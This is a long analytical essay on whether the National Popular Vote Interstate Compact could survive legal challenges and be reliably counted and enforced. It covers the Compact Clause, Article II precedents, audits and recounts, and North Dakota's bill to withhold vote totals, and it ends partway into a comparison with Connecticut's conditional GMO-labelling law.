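No court appears to have ruled on whether the compact is constitutional, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no lawsuit against it. Saksa (2026), in *A plan to sidestep the Electoral College may fail in court*, expects conservative groups to sue once the compact's members reach 270 electoral votes and it takes effect. A brief from the America First Policy Institute, which opposes the compact, predicts immediate legal challenges at that point (Pingel and Wanic, 2026, *The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*).

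### Why a dormant law is hard to challenge

Federal courts decide only real disputes. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The dispute must also be ripe, meaning the injury has happened or soon will and does not depend on events that may never occur.

So far the compact has injured nobody. In every election since California joined in 2011, the state has appointed the electors of the candidate who won there. A Californian who wants the state to keep doing so would be harmed only if states with 48 more electoral votes joined, the members still held a majority on July 20 of an election year, and a candidate who lost California then won the national popular vote. A federal judge would almost certainly dismiss that voter's case today. Some state courts have looser rules on standing, but they too have little reason to rule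 on a compact that has not taken effect.

The delay has helped the campaign by sparing members from having to defend their laws in court while other states were deciding whether to join. But it also means Pennsylvania and Michigan must decide without knowing whether the compact would survive a court challenge.

Once the compact is active, a state outside it would be an obvious plaintiff, but two precedents would make it harder to get the case heard. In 1966 Delaware and 11 other states sued New York in the Supreme Court over winner-take-all, arguing that it favoured large states, and the Court declined to hear the case. In December 2020 Texas tried to sue Pennsylvania and three other states over how they had run that year's election, and the Court dismissed the case because Texas had not shown a legally recognised interest in how other states conduct their elections. A state challenging the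 compact would have a better argument than Texas had, because it could argue that the compact makes its electoral votes irrelevant.

A presidential candidate could establish standing more easily. In January 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* that candidates can challenge the rules for counting votes in their own elections. The federal government could also try to sue, since the Compact Clause exists partly to protect its authority. Standing is therefore more likely to delay a ruling than to prevent one.

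### Appointing electors by other states' votes

Article II of the Constitution lets each state appoint its electors in whatever "Manner" its legislature directs. The compact relies on reading "Manner" to include a method that depends mostly on votes cast in other states.

The leading case is *McPherson v. Blacker* (1892). Michigan had replaced winner-take-all with a system in which each congressional district chose an elector, and opponents argued that Article II did not allow it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It noted that in the country's first decades some legislatures had chosen electors themselves, while other states had used statewide elections, district elections or a mix of these methods. The Court concluded that legislatures have "plenary power" (full power) over the appointment of electors. Supporters of the compact reason that if a legislature may appoint electors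 without holding a popular vote, it may also appoint them based on the national popular vote.

Opponents reply that Michigan was still following the choices of people in Michigan. They also point out that no state in the founding period appointed electors according to a national vote, and that the framers expected each state's electors to represent that state. The historical point is fairly weak, because several legislatures still chose the electors then, so there was no national popular vote to follow. The point about representation is more serious. The Congressional Research Service concluded in October 2019 that the text of Article II sets no limit on a state's method, but that no precedent was close enough to settle the question.

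In July 2020, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Chiafalo v. Washington* that a state can punish an elector who breaks a pledge to vote for a particular candidate. Brookings' *Supreme Court’s faithless electors decision validates case for the National Popular Vote* argues that the decision supports the compact because it confirmed that states have broad authority over their electors. Justice Clarence Thomas went further in a separate opinion, reasoning that a state has every power over electors that the Constitution does not take away.

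But on the day of the ruling, The New York Sun's *The Big Test of Electoral College Is Yet To Come* asked whether a state could also make its electors vote against its own voters. *Chiafalo* did not settle that question. The majority wrote that Washington's electors had no ground for reversing the vote of millions of the state's citizens, but under the compact Washington might one day appoint electors who reverse that vote. The majority also noted that other parts of the Constitution still limit how a state appoints electors.

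*The Supreme Court Tees Up Electoral College Reform* (Wegman, 2026) describes the justices as "nearly unanimous" for over a century in the cases that prepared the way for the compact. That record is good evidence that the Court reads Article II broadly, but weaker evidence that it would uphold the compact, because in both *McPherson* and *Chiafalo* the state was acting alone and following its own residents' votes.

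Olson (2026), in *The “Compact” To Bypass The Electoral College Is Too Clever By Half*, raises two further difficulties. One is that the Constitution tells states to appoint electors, and it is not clear that they may delegate this to a formula. But winner-take-all is also a formula. The compact differs in that officials in other states would supply most of the vote counts.

A state's own constitution may also not let residents of other states determine its electoral votes. In *Moore v. Harper* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state constitutions can restrict what legislatures do about congressional elections, and a challenger could argue that the same applies to presidential electors. Such a ruling would cover only one state, but it might be enough to stop the compact from operating. If the compact took effect with the smallest possible group of new states, losing any member would leave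 it short of the 270 electoral votes it needs.

### Does the compact need Congress's consent?

The Compact Clause forbids a state, without the consent of Congress, to "enter into any Agreement or Compact with another State". The Supreme Court has not read this literally, as covering every deal between two states, since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over a boundary the two states had agreed on decades earlier. Justice Stephen Field wrote that states need consent only for a combination that increases their political power in a way that may "encroach upon or interfere with the just supremacy of the United States". Congress could have no objection, for example, to one state buying land from another.

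Some supporters have argued that the clause does not apply. Akhil Amar thought the states would create no new interstate body and would each be using a power they already had. The Congressional Research Service was not persuaded. It found that the Court's definition of a compact also covers mutual promises that no party can freely cancel, and the withdrawal freeze makes the members' promises look like that.

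The Supreme Court explained its test most fully in 1978, in *U.S. Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Comm'n*. Large companies had challenged the Multistate Tax Compact, an agreement to make state taxes more uniform, because Congress had never approved it. That compact also had an activation threshold, taking effect only after seven states had joined. The Court upheld it by 7 votes to 2. The majority held that the number of members did not matter unless the agreement increased the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. It noted three features that suggested the tax compact did not do this, and the National Popular Vote compact clearly shares only one of them.

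| Feature the Court noted | Multistate Tax Compact | National Popular Vote compact |
|---|---|---|
| States use only powers they already have | Yes | Yes, if Article II allows the method |
| States give no sovereign power to a joint body | Yes | Yes, since there is no joint body |
| States can leave at any time | Yes | No, because of the withdrawal freeze |

Hans von Spakovsky of the Heritage Foundation has argued that an agreement without all three features needs Congress's consent. Langsam (2025), in *The Compact Clause and the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, replies that the Court listed the features as evidence, not requirements, and that its only test was the effect on federal power. Langsam's reading fits the opinion better. Even if a court disagreed, the severability clause might let it strike down only the freeze.

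The compact has a strong defence on federal power. The Court allowed the Multistate Tax Compact even though it dealt with taxes and interstate commerce, where Congress has extensive powers. The power to appoint electors, by contrast, belongs to the states. Langsam notes that even Derek Muller, a law professor and one of the compact's most influential critics, has called it "doubtful" that the compact would interfere with federal sovereignty.

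Critics have found one federal power that the compact would reduce. The House of Representatives chooses the president when no candidate has an electoral majority, and an active compact would nearly always prevent such a vote. The House has decided only two presidential elections, in 1801 and 1825, so the loss would be small in practice. But in 1978 the Court considered an agreement's potential effects as well as its actual ones, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that the case law did not settle whether this loss would be enough to require Congress's consent. The campaign answers that Congress has never treated this power as a reason not to change the size of the House, even though doing so changes the chance of a tied election.

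### The states outside the compact

Muller's main objection, made in a 2007 article, is that an agreement also needs congressional consent if it takes political power away from states that have not joined. If all five new Democratic states entered the compact, the other 27 states would have 255 electoral votes, and everyone would know before the campaign started that those votes could not change the result.

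Langsam replies that the Court has considered outside states only to judge the effect on the federal government. States also regularly reduce one another's influence. When most of them adopted winner-take-all in the early nineteenth century, they made swing states more important and safe states less so, and they did not need Congress's permission. In every election, some states' electoral votes make no difference, either because they go to the loser or because the winner already has enough.

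Muller answers that today this becomes clear only after the votes are in, so any state might turn out to matter. Under the compact, a state outside it never could. That difference is real, but the people who live in those states would have as much say as anyone else, and many would have more than they do now. A court would have to decide whether the Constitution protects a state government's influence through its electors or only its right to appoint them.

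The precedents support both sides. Justice Byron White's dissent in *U.S. Steel* would cause the compact serious trouble if the Court adopted it. He thought harm to outside states was enough to require consent. He also objected to the activation threshold, because a state that knows others are bound can do things it would not risk alone. He argued that the Compact Clause would have no purpose if states needed no consent for anything they could do separately. The majority answered that joint action is a problem only when it threatens federal authority.

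In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), however, the Court said that certain state banking laws did not increase some states' power "at the expense of other States", which suggests that such an effect might bear on whether a compact needs Congress's consent. When the members held 195 electoral votes, Election Law Blog argued that more recent decisions such as *Texas v. New Mexico* (2018) also favour requiring consent. The Court repeated in that case an old statement that the clause protects other states from agreements that might injure them. But the case concerned a water compact that Congress had already approved, so the justices did not have to decide which compacts need approval.

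As of October 2025, the Supreme Court had never struck down an agreement between states for lack of congressional consent, according to Langsam. That record favours the compact, but none of the earlier agreements changed how the country chooses its president. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that the compact's effect on outside states was still debated and would probably cause considerable litigation. That is still a fair description. If the compact loses in court, its effect on outside states seems the most likely reason.

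### How Congress would consent

Congress normally consents to a compact by passing an act or joint resolution, sometimes with conditions. Both chambers must approve the measure, and the president can sign or veto it, though vetoes have been rare. The Compact Clause mentions only Congress, but Olson also thinks consent would probably take the form of a law that the president could veto.

Congress can also consent implicitly. In *Virginia v. Tennessee*, the Court found that Congress had accepted the boundary by relying on it for years in other laws. The compact has no such history. Supporters might argue that Congress had accepted it by counting the members' electoral votes, but the count would come after the election and would be a weak substitute for a law.

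Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so from January 2027 their leaders can bring a consent bill to a vote, which was hardly conceivable under Republican control. But President Trump will be in office until January 20, 2029, after the electors have voted and Congress has counted their votes. If he vetoed a consent bill, it could become law in time for the 2028 election only if two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him. With all members present, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including many Republicans. Opponents in the Senate can also usually prevent a vote on a bill unless 60 senators agree to hold one.

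Democrats could attach consent to a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto, but he could refuse to sign until they removed it. Their majorities may matter more for protecting the District of Columbia's membership in the compact. Congress has authority over the District's laws and could cancel that membership, which would be enough to undo a narrow majority of electoral votes, but a Democratic Congress is very unlikely to do so.

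Supporters also have to decide whether to ask Congress for consent. The campaign holds that the compact does not need it but has been seeking support in Congress anyway, which Election Law Blog took as a sign that the campaign was starting to think consent was necessary. The campaign may only want consent in case the courts require it. If the attempt failed, though, opponents could tell the Supreme Court that Congress had considered the compact and had not approved it. Even if Congress consented, that would answer only the Compact Clause objection, since Congress cannot permit states to violate another part of the Constitution.

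### Going around the amendment procedure

The Washington Examiner's *National Popular Vote is a direct attack on the Constitution* (2026) objects that the compact tries to nullify the Electoral College without amending the Constitution. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then ratification by 38 states. The compact could take effect with only 23 states and the District of Columbia if the five new Democratic states join.

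The objection is reasonable as a statement about legitimacy. The framers of the Constitution wanted major changes to have broad support, and the compact's backers have described it as an "end run". Bauer (2026), in *A “Political Earthquake”?*, expects a fierce fight over legitimacy even if the courts uphold the compact, partly because only one party's states have supported it so far.

The compact also has no expiry date, while Congress usually gives states seven years to ratify an amendment. On that schedule, the compact would have failed in February 2013, when only eight states and the District of Columbia had joined. But Article V, which contains the amendment procedure, does not require a deadline, and the Constitution does not set one for state laws or compacts.

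As a legal argument, the objection depends on the answer to the Article II question. States need an amendment to do something the Constitution forbids, but not to use a power it gives them. They transformed presidential elections without an amendment when they moved from choosing electors in their legislatures to holding popular elections, and again when they adopted winner-take-all.

Opponents can cite *U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995), in which the Supreme Court struck down state laws limiting how many terms members of Congress could serve. States had argued that their power over the "Manner" of congressional elections allowed these limits, but the Court ruled that such a fundamental change required a constitutional amendment. The precedent fits the compact only loosely, because the states were adding to qualifications for Congress that the Constitution lists. The Constitution prescribes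 no method for appointing electors. Still, the case shows that the Court will look at what a state election law does as well as how the state describes it.

The compact is also easier to undo than an amendment, since one or two states could restore the old system by withdrawing. This helps the legal case for the compact, but it is a drawback for people who want a lasting national vote.

### Equal protection and voting rights

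The Fourteenth Amendment requires each state to give people within its jurisdiction the equal protection of its laws. Olson expects challengers to argue that the compact violates this by combining votes from states with different voting rules. For example, people in prison can vote in Maine and Vermont but not in most other states, and deadlines for postal ballots vary too. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the Supreme Court stopped Florida's recount because officials in different counties were judging similar ballots by different standards.

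Florida was responsible for all of those counties, though. No state controls another state's election rules, and under the compact California would count a vote from Texas exactly as it counts one from Los Angeles. A challenger would have to persuade a court that California treats its own residents unequally by accepting totals produced under other states' rules. If a court agreed, Congress might be able to solve the problem by setting uniform rules. In *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970), the Court upheld Congress's power to lower the voting age for presidential elections.

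Courts have also been reluctant to strike down a state's method of appointing electors on equal protection grounds. A federal court upheld winner-take-all in 1968, and the Supreme Court affirmed. In 2018 Equal Citizens, a nonprofit founded by the law professor Lawrence Lessig, organised new lawsuits against winner-take-all in Massachusetts, Texas, South Carolina and California. It lost every case in the trial court and again on appeal. These rulings suggest that a system can give voters very unequal influence and still satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment, though they do not decide whether the compact is constitutional.

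David Gringer argued in the *Columbia Law Review* that a national count would dilute minority votes, in violation of Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. If a minority group makes up 30% of the voters in a state with 3% of the country's voters, its support could easily decide a statewide election, but those same people are only 0.9% of the national electorate.

The example leaves out the group's members in other states, whose votes would also count. It also assumes a competitive state. In a safe state, 30% of the voters can all support the losing candidate without affecting the result. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, National Popular Vote replies that the compact would make every vote equal and that the precedents on dilution concern elections to legislative bodies, not to a single office.

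Gringer also argued that some states would need federal approval before joining, under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court made that section unenforceable in 2013 by striking down the formula that determined which states it covered. A year earlier, the Justice Department had reviewed California's membership under the act and declined to challenge it. That is the closest thing so far to an official legal decision on the compact, though it covered only one statute. The Compact Clause looks like a greater threat to the compact than either voting rights or equal protection.

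### From activation to a Supreme Court ruling

National Popular Vote expects the attorney general of an outside state to bring the main challenge. The Constitution lets one state sue another directly in the Supreme Court, so a single case could settle the matter quickly. But the Court often declines such cases, as it did when Delaware and Texas sued. Challengers would be wise to sue in lower courts at the same time, with a candidate or a voter as the plaintiff. Claims based on a state's constitution would go to that state's courts.

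The campaign also argues that courts settle disputes of this kind before an election. The Supreme Court decided *McPherson* in October 1892, a few weeks before the vote. The ruling on winner-take-all came in July 1968. The justices heard *Chiafalo* on May 13, 2020, and decided it on July 6. These examples show that the courts can act in time, but the last two disputes began in earlier years. *Chiafalo* arose from the 2016 election, so the lower courts had more than three years to consider it.

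The compact might allow only a few months. Because of Michigan's 90-day delay for new laws, it may not be in effect until around March 2028, even if all five legislatures act in 2027. A plausible timetable, assuming the courts hurry, would look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The last states needed pass the compact |
| Late 2027 | First lawsuits; states argue that they are premature |
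| February or March 2028 | Michigan's law takes effect and members reach 270 |
| March to May 2028 | Lower courts rule; losing side asks the Supreme Court for an urgent hearing |
| May to early July 2028 | Supreme Court hears the case and rules |
| July 20, 2028 | The compact governs the election if members still hold a majority |

A judge could hear a challenge in late 2027, since courts sometimes review a law before it takes effect if the injury is nearly certain. But the states could reply that the injury is not certain, because a member might still withdraw or a petition might suspend Michigan's law. A cautious court might wait until July 20, 2028. If the last state does not join until the spring or summer of 2028, a Supreme Court ruling before July 20 is unlikely.

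Opponents might prefer to wait until after an election anyway. Trent England, who leads Save Our States, a group that defends the Electoral College, suggested in 2021 that somebody could sue then and that one judge could "just strike the compact down". National Popular Vote replies that courts apply a doctrine called laches, which bars people from delaying a claim unreasonably to another party's disadvantage. Judges do dislike challengers who wait to see who won. But they have discretion over laches, and it would be hard to apply to someone who had sued in 2027 and been told it was too early.

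The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 also gives presidential candidates a fast way to challenge a state's certification of its electors on federal grounds after an election. A three-judge panel hears the case, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. A losing candidate would probably use this process.

It is uncertain how the justices would rule. Langsam thinks the Compact Clause would be no obstacle. Bauer, a Democratic lawyer who was White House counsel under Barack Obama, thinks the Court would be unlikely to uphold the compact, even though most of the opposition to it comes from Republicans. The precedents are somewhat better for the compact than Bauer's prediction implies, but they would still allow the justices to decide either way.

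### A ruling against the compact after July 20, 2028

The consequences of losing would depend on the reason.

| Reason for the ruling | Effect on the compact | What could revive it |
|---|---|---|
| Article II does not allow the method | Ends it everywhere | A constitutional amendment |
| Congress has not consented | Stops it until Congress does | A law consenting to it |
| A state's constitution forbids it | Removes that state's electoral votes | A change to that constitution, or another state joining |
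| Different voting rules violate equal protection | Probably stops it | Uniform federal rules |

If the Supreme Court struck the compact down between July 20 and Election Day, the members would go back to their old rules. Officials could manage this fairly easily, because every member would be holding a statewide election anyway. It would be harder for the campaigns, which might have spent the summer seeking votes in California and Texas and would suddenly need to win Pennsylvania. The Court discourages federal judges from changing election rules shortly before a vote, and this might lead it to postpone a ruling, although postponement would carry a greater risk.

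A ruling between Election Day on November 7 and the electors' vote on December 19 could change who becomes president. Suppose the 2016 votes were repeated with the five new states in the compact. The Democrat would win under the compact because she had more votes nationwide. If the Court then struck the compact down in late November, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have to appoint Republican electors, and the Republican would win. Legislatures could not respond by adopting a new way to appoint electors, since the 2022 act requires states to use laws they passed before Election Day.

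If a court struck down the compact after the election, the losing side would have good reason to feel cheated, because candidates and voters had acted on rules that no longer applied. A Pennsylvania Republican might have campaigned in other states, and a Texas Democrat might have voted only because the national total was going to count. The judges would also know which candidate their decision favoured. In most years the ruling would change only the size of the victory, but in 2000 or 2016 it would have changed who became president.

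Once the electors have voted, a court could do little in practice to change the result. After January 20, 2029, a ruling against the compact would not remove the new president and would affect only elections from 2032 onwards.

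## Whether states could count, comply and be held to the compact

Even if the courts let the compact govern an election, its members would depend on other states to report accurate vote totals and on each other to appoint the winner's electors. If a state reported a wrong total, members who kept their promise could appoint electors for the wrong candidate, which would be a failure to verify. A member might also refuse to appoint the winner's electors even though every member knew who had won, which would be a failure to comply. Better audits would help against wrong totals, but only a court could do much about a refusal.

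### Adding up 51 totals

Each member state would add up the national vote on its own. States outside the compact do not have to send their totals to the members, but federal law requires every state's executive to issue a certificate of ascertainment at least six days before the electors meet. The certificate lists the state's electors and the votes for each candidate, and the National Archives must make it public. *Every Vote Equal* suggests that the members choose one official to collect the figures for all of them.

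Adding up the votes is easy, but members must treat each state's official total as conclusive, even if they don't trust it. MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest and Berkeley statistician Philip Stark argue in *The National Popular Vote (NPV) proposal for U.S. Presidential Elections* (2024) that this makes the compact unsafe because it removes "critical bulkheads". An error in one state can affect only that state's electors today, but under the compact it could change the electors of every member.

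John Koza, the compact's originator, answered them in February 2025 in *Call for Correction of False Statements*, arguing that the existing courts and federal law already provide the checks they want.

### Who could contest a false total

Rivest and Stark wrote that the compact offers "no way for any party to push back" on a state's figures, even if the state reported a billion votes for one candidate. Koza replied that a candidate can challenge a count through state administrative proceedings such as recounts, the lower state courts, the state supreme court, the lower federal courts and the US Supreme Court. Koza is clearly right. Candidates used all of these in Florida in 2000, and the compact would leave them in place, so a state that reported a billion votes would be in court within days.

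But these remedies are for candidates, and a member state that doubted another state's total would have no obvious remedy of its own. Koza himself cites the Supreme Court's refusal in 2020 to let Texas challenge Pennsylvania's election. That refusal supports Rivest and Stark's narrower claim that member states could not demand evidence for the totals they must use.

Candidates could also struggle to get recounts, because states wrote their recount laws to settle who won the state. Arizona, for example, allows a recount only if the margin is 0.5% or less. A candidate who lost there by 20 points but believed the true margin was 15 could not get one, although those five points might decide a national count. *Every Vote Equal* also criticizes such laws because they can correct a small error but not a large one.

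Koza also relies on the three-judge federal court that Congress created in 2022 to hear disputes over the "issuance" and "transmission" of a state's certificate. The court could therefore order a governor to send a missing certificate, but no case has tested whether it would examine the accuracy of the vote totals.

### Larger margins, but more places to cheat

Koza's best argument is that someone trying to change the result would usually need many more false votes under the compact, because national margins are larger. From 2000 to 2024, the winner's lead in the states that decided the election averaged 279,628 votes, while the lead in the national popular vote averaged 4,327,902. The present system also contains errors less well than the bulkhead comparison suggests, since 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 election. Rivest and Stark (2025) acknowledged in a revised version that a few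 swing states may decide an election, but they kept their objection.

Koza counts how many votes a cheat would need, while Rivest and Stark ask where those votes could come from. A dishonest official in Wyoming has no reason to invent Republican votes for president today, because the Republican will carry the state anyway, but under the compact those votes would add to the candidate's national total. Inventing hundreds of thousands of them would still be hard to hide, because the total would have to fit the precinct returns and the number of registered voters. The compact would offer better protection against small errors and frauds, but less against a large error in a state that nobody watches closely.

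### Audits that check the winner but not the total

Stark developed the risk-limiting audit, in which officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' record of them. The audit gives strong evidence that the reported winner won the state, but it does not check the exact totals. Rivest and Stark point out that an audit would still confirm the right winner if a state reported 20% too many votes for every candidate.

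Under the compact, such an error could matter a great deal. Clinton led California by almost 4.27 million votes in 2016. Raising every candidate's total there by 20% would have added about 850,000 votes to her national lead, which is more than Gore's lead in 2000. The audit would still have correctly found that she won California.

Koza replies that the protection Rivest and Stark want to preserve barely exists. In 2024 only two of the seven swing states, Georgia and Nevada, conducted a risk-limiting audit of the presidential race. Pennsylvania audited its race for state treasurer instead. Georgia's officials examined 753,651 ballots and found errors of 11 votes in Trump's total and six in Harris's. Koza thinks it is unreasonable to demand audits in all 50 states before adopting the compact while accepting the current system, in which none of the deciding states audited the presidential vote.

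That criticism is fair, but the problem remains. Pennsylvania can decide on its own to audit its presidential vote and confirm that it appointed the right electors. Under the compact, it would also need reliable figures from every other state, including states that want the compact to fail. Koza accepts that states auditing separately would need a different method, which estimates the size of each candidate's lead and usually requires checking more ballots.

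Both sides agree that a federal audit could solve this, and they disagree mainly about timing. Rivest and Stark want the audit in place before any state relies on the compact. Koza thinks Congress will not create one until it is needed. Congress did not pass a 2009 bill to create one, so member states could easily end up using the compact without an audit.

### No national recount

Nobody could order a national recount under the compact. Sean Parnell of Save Our States, which defends the Electoral College, told Rhode Island legislators in 2025 that a very close national vote would produce only "a partial recount", because many states' laws would not allow a recount. But recounts are already hard to get, according to a memo filed with Koza's paper. Since 2000, candidates or their supporters have sought statewide recounts in six states that decided an election, and only two took place, in Wisconsin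 in 2016 and Georgia in 2020.

Koza also argues that a national recount would almost never matter. Of 6,929 statewide general elections from 2000 to 2023, only 36 led to recounts, and three of those changed the winner. The change in the original winner's votes had a standard deviation of 1,134 votes. If errors in the 50 states and the District are independent, they partly cancel out, so the national standard deviation is 1,134 times the square root of 51, or about 8,100 votes. Koza concludes that a national recount would almost certainly change the lead by less than three times that, about 24,300 votes, and that only one election in 324 would be close enough to reverse.

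The first conclusion is reasonable for ordinary counting mistakes but less convincing for a software fault that affects many states in the same direction, because those errors would not cancel out. The figure of one in 324 also looks too optimistic. In 1880, James Garfield led the national vote by fewer than 10,000 votes, though far fewer people voted then. An election that close under the compact would cause a serious dispute, and Congress or the states would need to write recount rules beforehand.

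### Different rules, one total

States would also add together votes cast under different rules. Ranked-choice voting lets voters list candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer that candidate's ballots to the voters' next choices. Suppose 45 voters rank A first, 40 rank B first and 15 rank C first. Of C's supporters, 12 rank B second and three rank A second. A leads by five votes in the first round, but B wins the final round by 52 to 48. The state could add either round's count to the national total.

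In early 2025, Maine, Alaska and the District of Columbia had ranked-choice rules for president. Rivest and Stark call the choice of which round to count arbitrary, while Koza replies that the law has settled it. The Maine and District laws require the final round to be used for the compact, and Alaska's Supreme Court has ruled that a count is not complete until that round.

This mostly answers the legal question but not whether the arrangement is fair. A Green Party supporter in Maine could vote Green and still help decide between the two leading candidates, while one in California could not. So far the effect is tiny, since minor parties won 31,439 votes in Maine and Alaska in 2024, or 0.02% of the national total. It would grow if large states adopted ranked-choice voting. *Toward a More Perfect Union* (Richie, Hynds and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to combine ranked-choice voting with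 the compact. Koza describes the proposal as pooling ranked ballots from several states.

A state could also change its rules to gain influence, for example by lowering its voting age, as Parnell suggests. Koza's side estimates that letting 17-year-olds vote would give one candidate a net gain of about 0.08% of the state's vote. In a state with 15 million voters, that would be 12,000 votes, too few to matter in most elections.

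Rivest and Stark describe a more drastic step, a "unanimity rule" under which a state would officially award every vote to its local winner. If Texas did this, the Republican would gain millions of votes in the national count. They doubt that anyone could successfully challenge such a rule, because federal law lets each state determine the vote under its own laws. Koza answers that federal law requires "the number of votes given or cast for each person", and that a unanimous total would not be that number.

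Koza's reading fits the words of the statute better. But he says that officials in member states would ignore the unanimous figure and use the real count. That is hard to reconcile with their duty to accept official totals as conclusive, and with his description of their job as simple addition. A candidate would be safer getting a court ruling against the rule before the election.

### North Dakota's plan to hide its totals

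Opponents have also tried to stop the count by withholding a state's figures. In 2021 Republican legislators in North Dakota introduced a bill that barred officials from releasing the number of votes for president until the electors had voted in every state. Officials could still publish percentages, and the bill made an exception for recounts and legal contests. According to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Engrossed Senate Bill No. 2271*, the ban, like the compact, would take effect only once states with a majority of electoral votes had adopted the compact.

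Its supporters were open about the purpose. Tara Ross, an author who defends the Electoral College, testified that the goal was "to confuse" the compact's count, as recorded in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2021 Senate Standing Committee Minutes* (2021). Curtis Olafson, a former state senator, argued that one state's missing total would be enough, because the compact requires its members to determine the votes in every state that holds a popular election.

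The plan would have created more of a legal difficulty than a practical one. The bill allowed the state to publish percentages to the nearest hundredth of a point, which is about 36 votes in a state where roughly 360,000 people vote. Anyone who knew how many people had voted for president could have worked out each candidate's total almost exactly, and other races on the same ballot would have given a good estimate of turnout. But the compact relies on official statements of the number of votes, and National Popular Vote says that members may not use estimates.

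The North Dakota Senate passed the bill 43–3 on February 17, 2021, according to the state's Legislative Assembly. The bill met more resistance in the House. Verified Voting (2021), a nonpartisan group that promotes reliable voting technology, warned that it could undermine trust in the count. The state's association of counties opposed it too.

A House committee replaced the whole text with a statement opposing the compact, and negotiators from both chambers then added a possible study of how to defeat it. The final *Engrossed Senate Bill No. 2271* urges Congress not to consent to the compact, directs legislative leaders to consider the study, and does not hide any votes. The House passed it 80–12 and the Senate 39–8, according to Vote Smart (2021), and the governor signed it on April 23.

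Similar bills failed elsewhere. *Statement by Former Michigan Republican State Chairman Saul Anuzis* (Anuzis, 2021) reports that a New Hampshire House committee unanimously rejected one in 2020, the South Dakota Senate defeated another 31–1, and bills in Mississippi died in committee in 2021. Anuzis had testified against the New Hampshire bill on behalf of National Popular Vote, but these outcomes are easy to check. They suggest that even legislators who dislike the compact are reluctant to hide their own state's results, though they might be less reluctant if the compact were about to take effect.

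Such a law would now be harder to defend. Ross called the federal reporting rules vague in 2021, but the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 set a firm deadline for the certificate. A state would have to either break federal law by leaving its totals off the certificate or include them and let the National Archives publish them. A candidate could ask the three-judge court to enforce the requirement. The compact does not specify whether its members could go ahead without the votes of a state that defied the court as well.

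### A member that wants to leave in November

Suppose the compact's members hold 272 electoral votes, and Republicans have won control of the government of one member, a state with 10 of those votes, since it joined. In November the state's voters choose the Republican, but the Democrat wins the national popular vote. The Democrat has also carried five electoral votes outside the compact, and so should win with 277. If the state gives its 10 votes to the Republican instead, the Republican wins by 271 to 267.

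A Democratic state that broke its promise would probably not change the result. If Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and Nevada had been members in 2024, Trump, who won the national vote, would have had 261 electoral votes from states outside the compact and needed only nine of the members' 272. Nearly every member would have had to defect to stop him. The greater danger is that a state that joined under Democrats would defect after it came under Republican control.

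In the example, the legislature meets in mid-November, repeals the compact and passes a law appointing the Republican electors. The governor signs both. The table shows the obstacles to this plan and how they would differ if the legislature had acted in August.

| Protection | Repeal in August | Repeal in November | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal freeze | Delays it until January | Delays it until January | Untested |
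| Contract law between states | Supports the freeze | Supports the freeze | Courts have enforced other compacts, but not one about electors |
| Federal election-day law | Does not stop it | Stops it | Clear wording, but no ruling on such a case |
| Three-judge federal court | Could hear a candidate's suit | Could hear a candidate's suit | Untested in such a dispute |

The freeze is a promise by one legislature that a later one may want to break. Normally a legislature can repeal any ordinary law its predecessors passed, even one that forbids its own repeal. The freeze therefore depends on the compact being a contract as well as a law.

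The Supreme Court has treated compacts as contracts. In *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951), it refused to let West Virginia escape a compact on river pollution by relying on its own court's reading of its constitution. In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), it allowed New Jersey to leave a compact about the port of New York, partly because the text did not address withdrawal. An explicit limit on withdrawal, like the freeze, should therefore carry weight. But Congress had consented to both compacts, which gave them the force of federal law.

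The state could also argue that the Constitution bars its legislature from signing away the power to appoint electors, even for six months. In *McPherson v. Blacker*, the Supreme Court quoted a Senate report saying that this power "can neither be taken away nor abdicated". Supporters could reply that the legislature used the power when it joined and can use it again after January. No court has had to choose between these arguments.

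In November, the members could rely on federal law even if the freeze were invalid. The Constitution lets Congress set the time for choosing electors, and the 2022 act requires states to appoint them under laws enacted before Election Day. The compact was still this state's law on that day, so a new rule passed two weeks later would come too late.

A repeal passed in August, along with a law restoring winner-take-all, would be more dangerous because it would be in place before Election Day, so the federal rule would not stop it. The members would depend on the freeze for the 110 days between July 20 and November 7, when polls might already show which candidate was likely to win the national vote.

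These rules would still have to be enforced. If the governor certified the Republican electors, the Democratic candidate could sue in the three-judge court. The suit would clearly be about issuing a certificate, unlike a dispute over whether another state's count was accurate. The court could order a corrected certificate, and the Supreme Court could hear an appeal before the electors met. The other member states could also sue for breach of contract, but they would have only a few weeks. A refusal to comply would at least be public, because the certificate names the electors, whereas a false vote total or secret AI training could go unnoticed.

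If the courts let an August repeal stand, the remaining members would hold only 262 electoral votes. The compact would still govern the election because its members held a majority of electoral votes on July 20, and its text does not release them when another member breaks its promise. California and New York would still have to appoint the national winner's electors, even though the remaining members' combined votes might no longer be enough to make that candidate president.

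## Other American laws that take effect only if other states act

The compact has never governed an election, so we can't learn from it what happens after a law of this kind takes effect. Legislatures have also made laws on food labels, library e-books and professional licences depend on other states acting, and some of those laws are old enough to have succeeded or failed.

### Labels on genetically modified food

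In 2013 and 2014, three New England states passed laws requiring labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut's and Maine's laws, unlike Vermont's, would take effect only if other states acted.

Connecticut acted first, in June 2013. Its law set two conditions, according to Justia's *2016 Connecticut General Statutes* (2016). Four other states, including one that bordered Connecticut, had to enact consistent labelling laws, and the northeastern states with such laws had to have a combined population of more than 20 million in the 2010 census. Labelling would begin on the October 1 after the state's consumer protection commissioner recognised that both conditions had been met.

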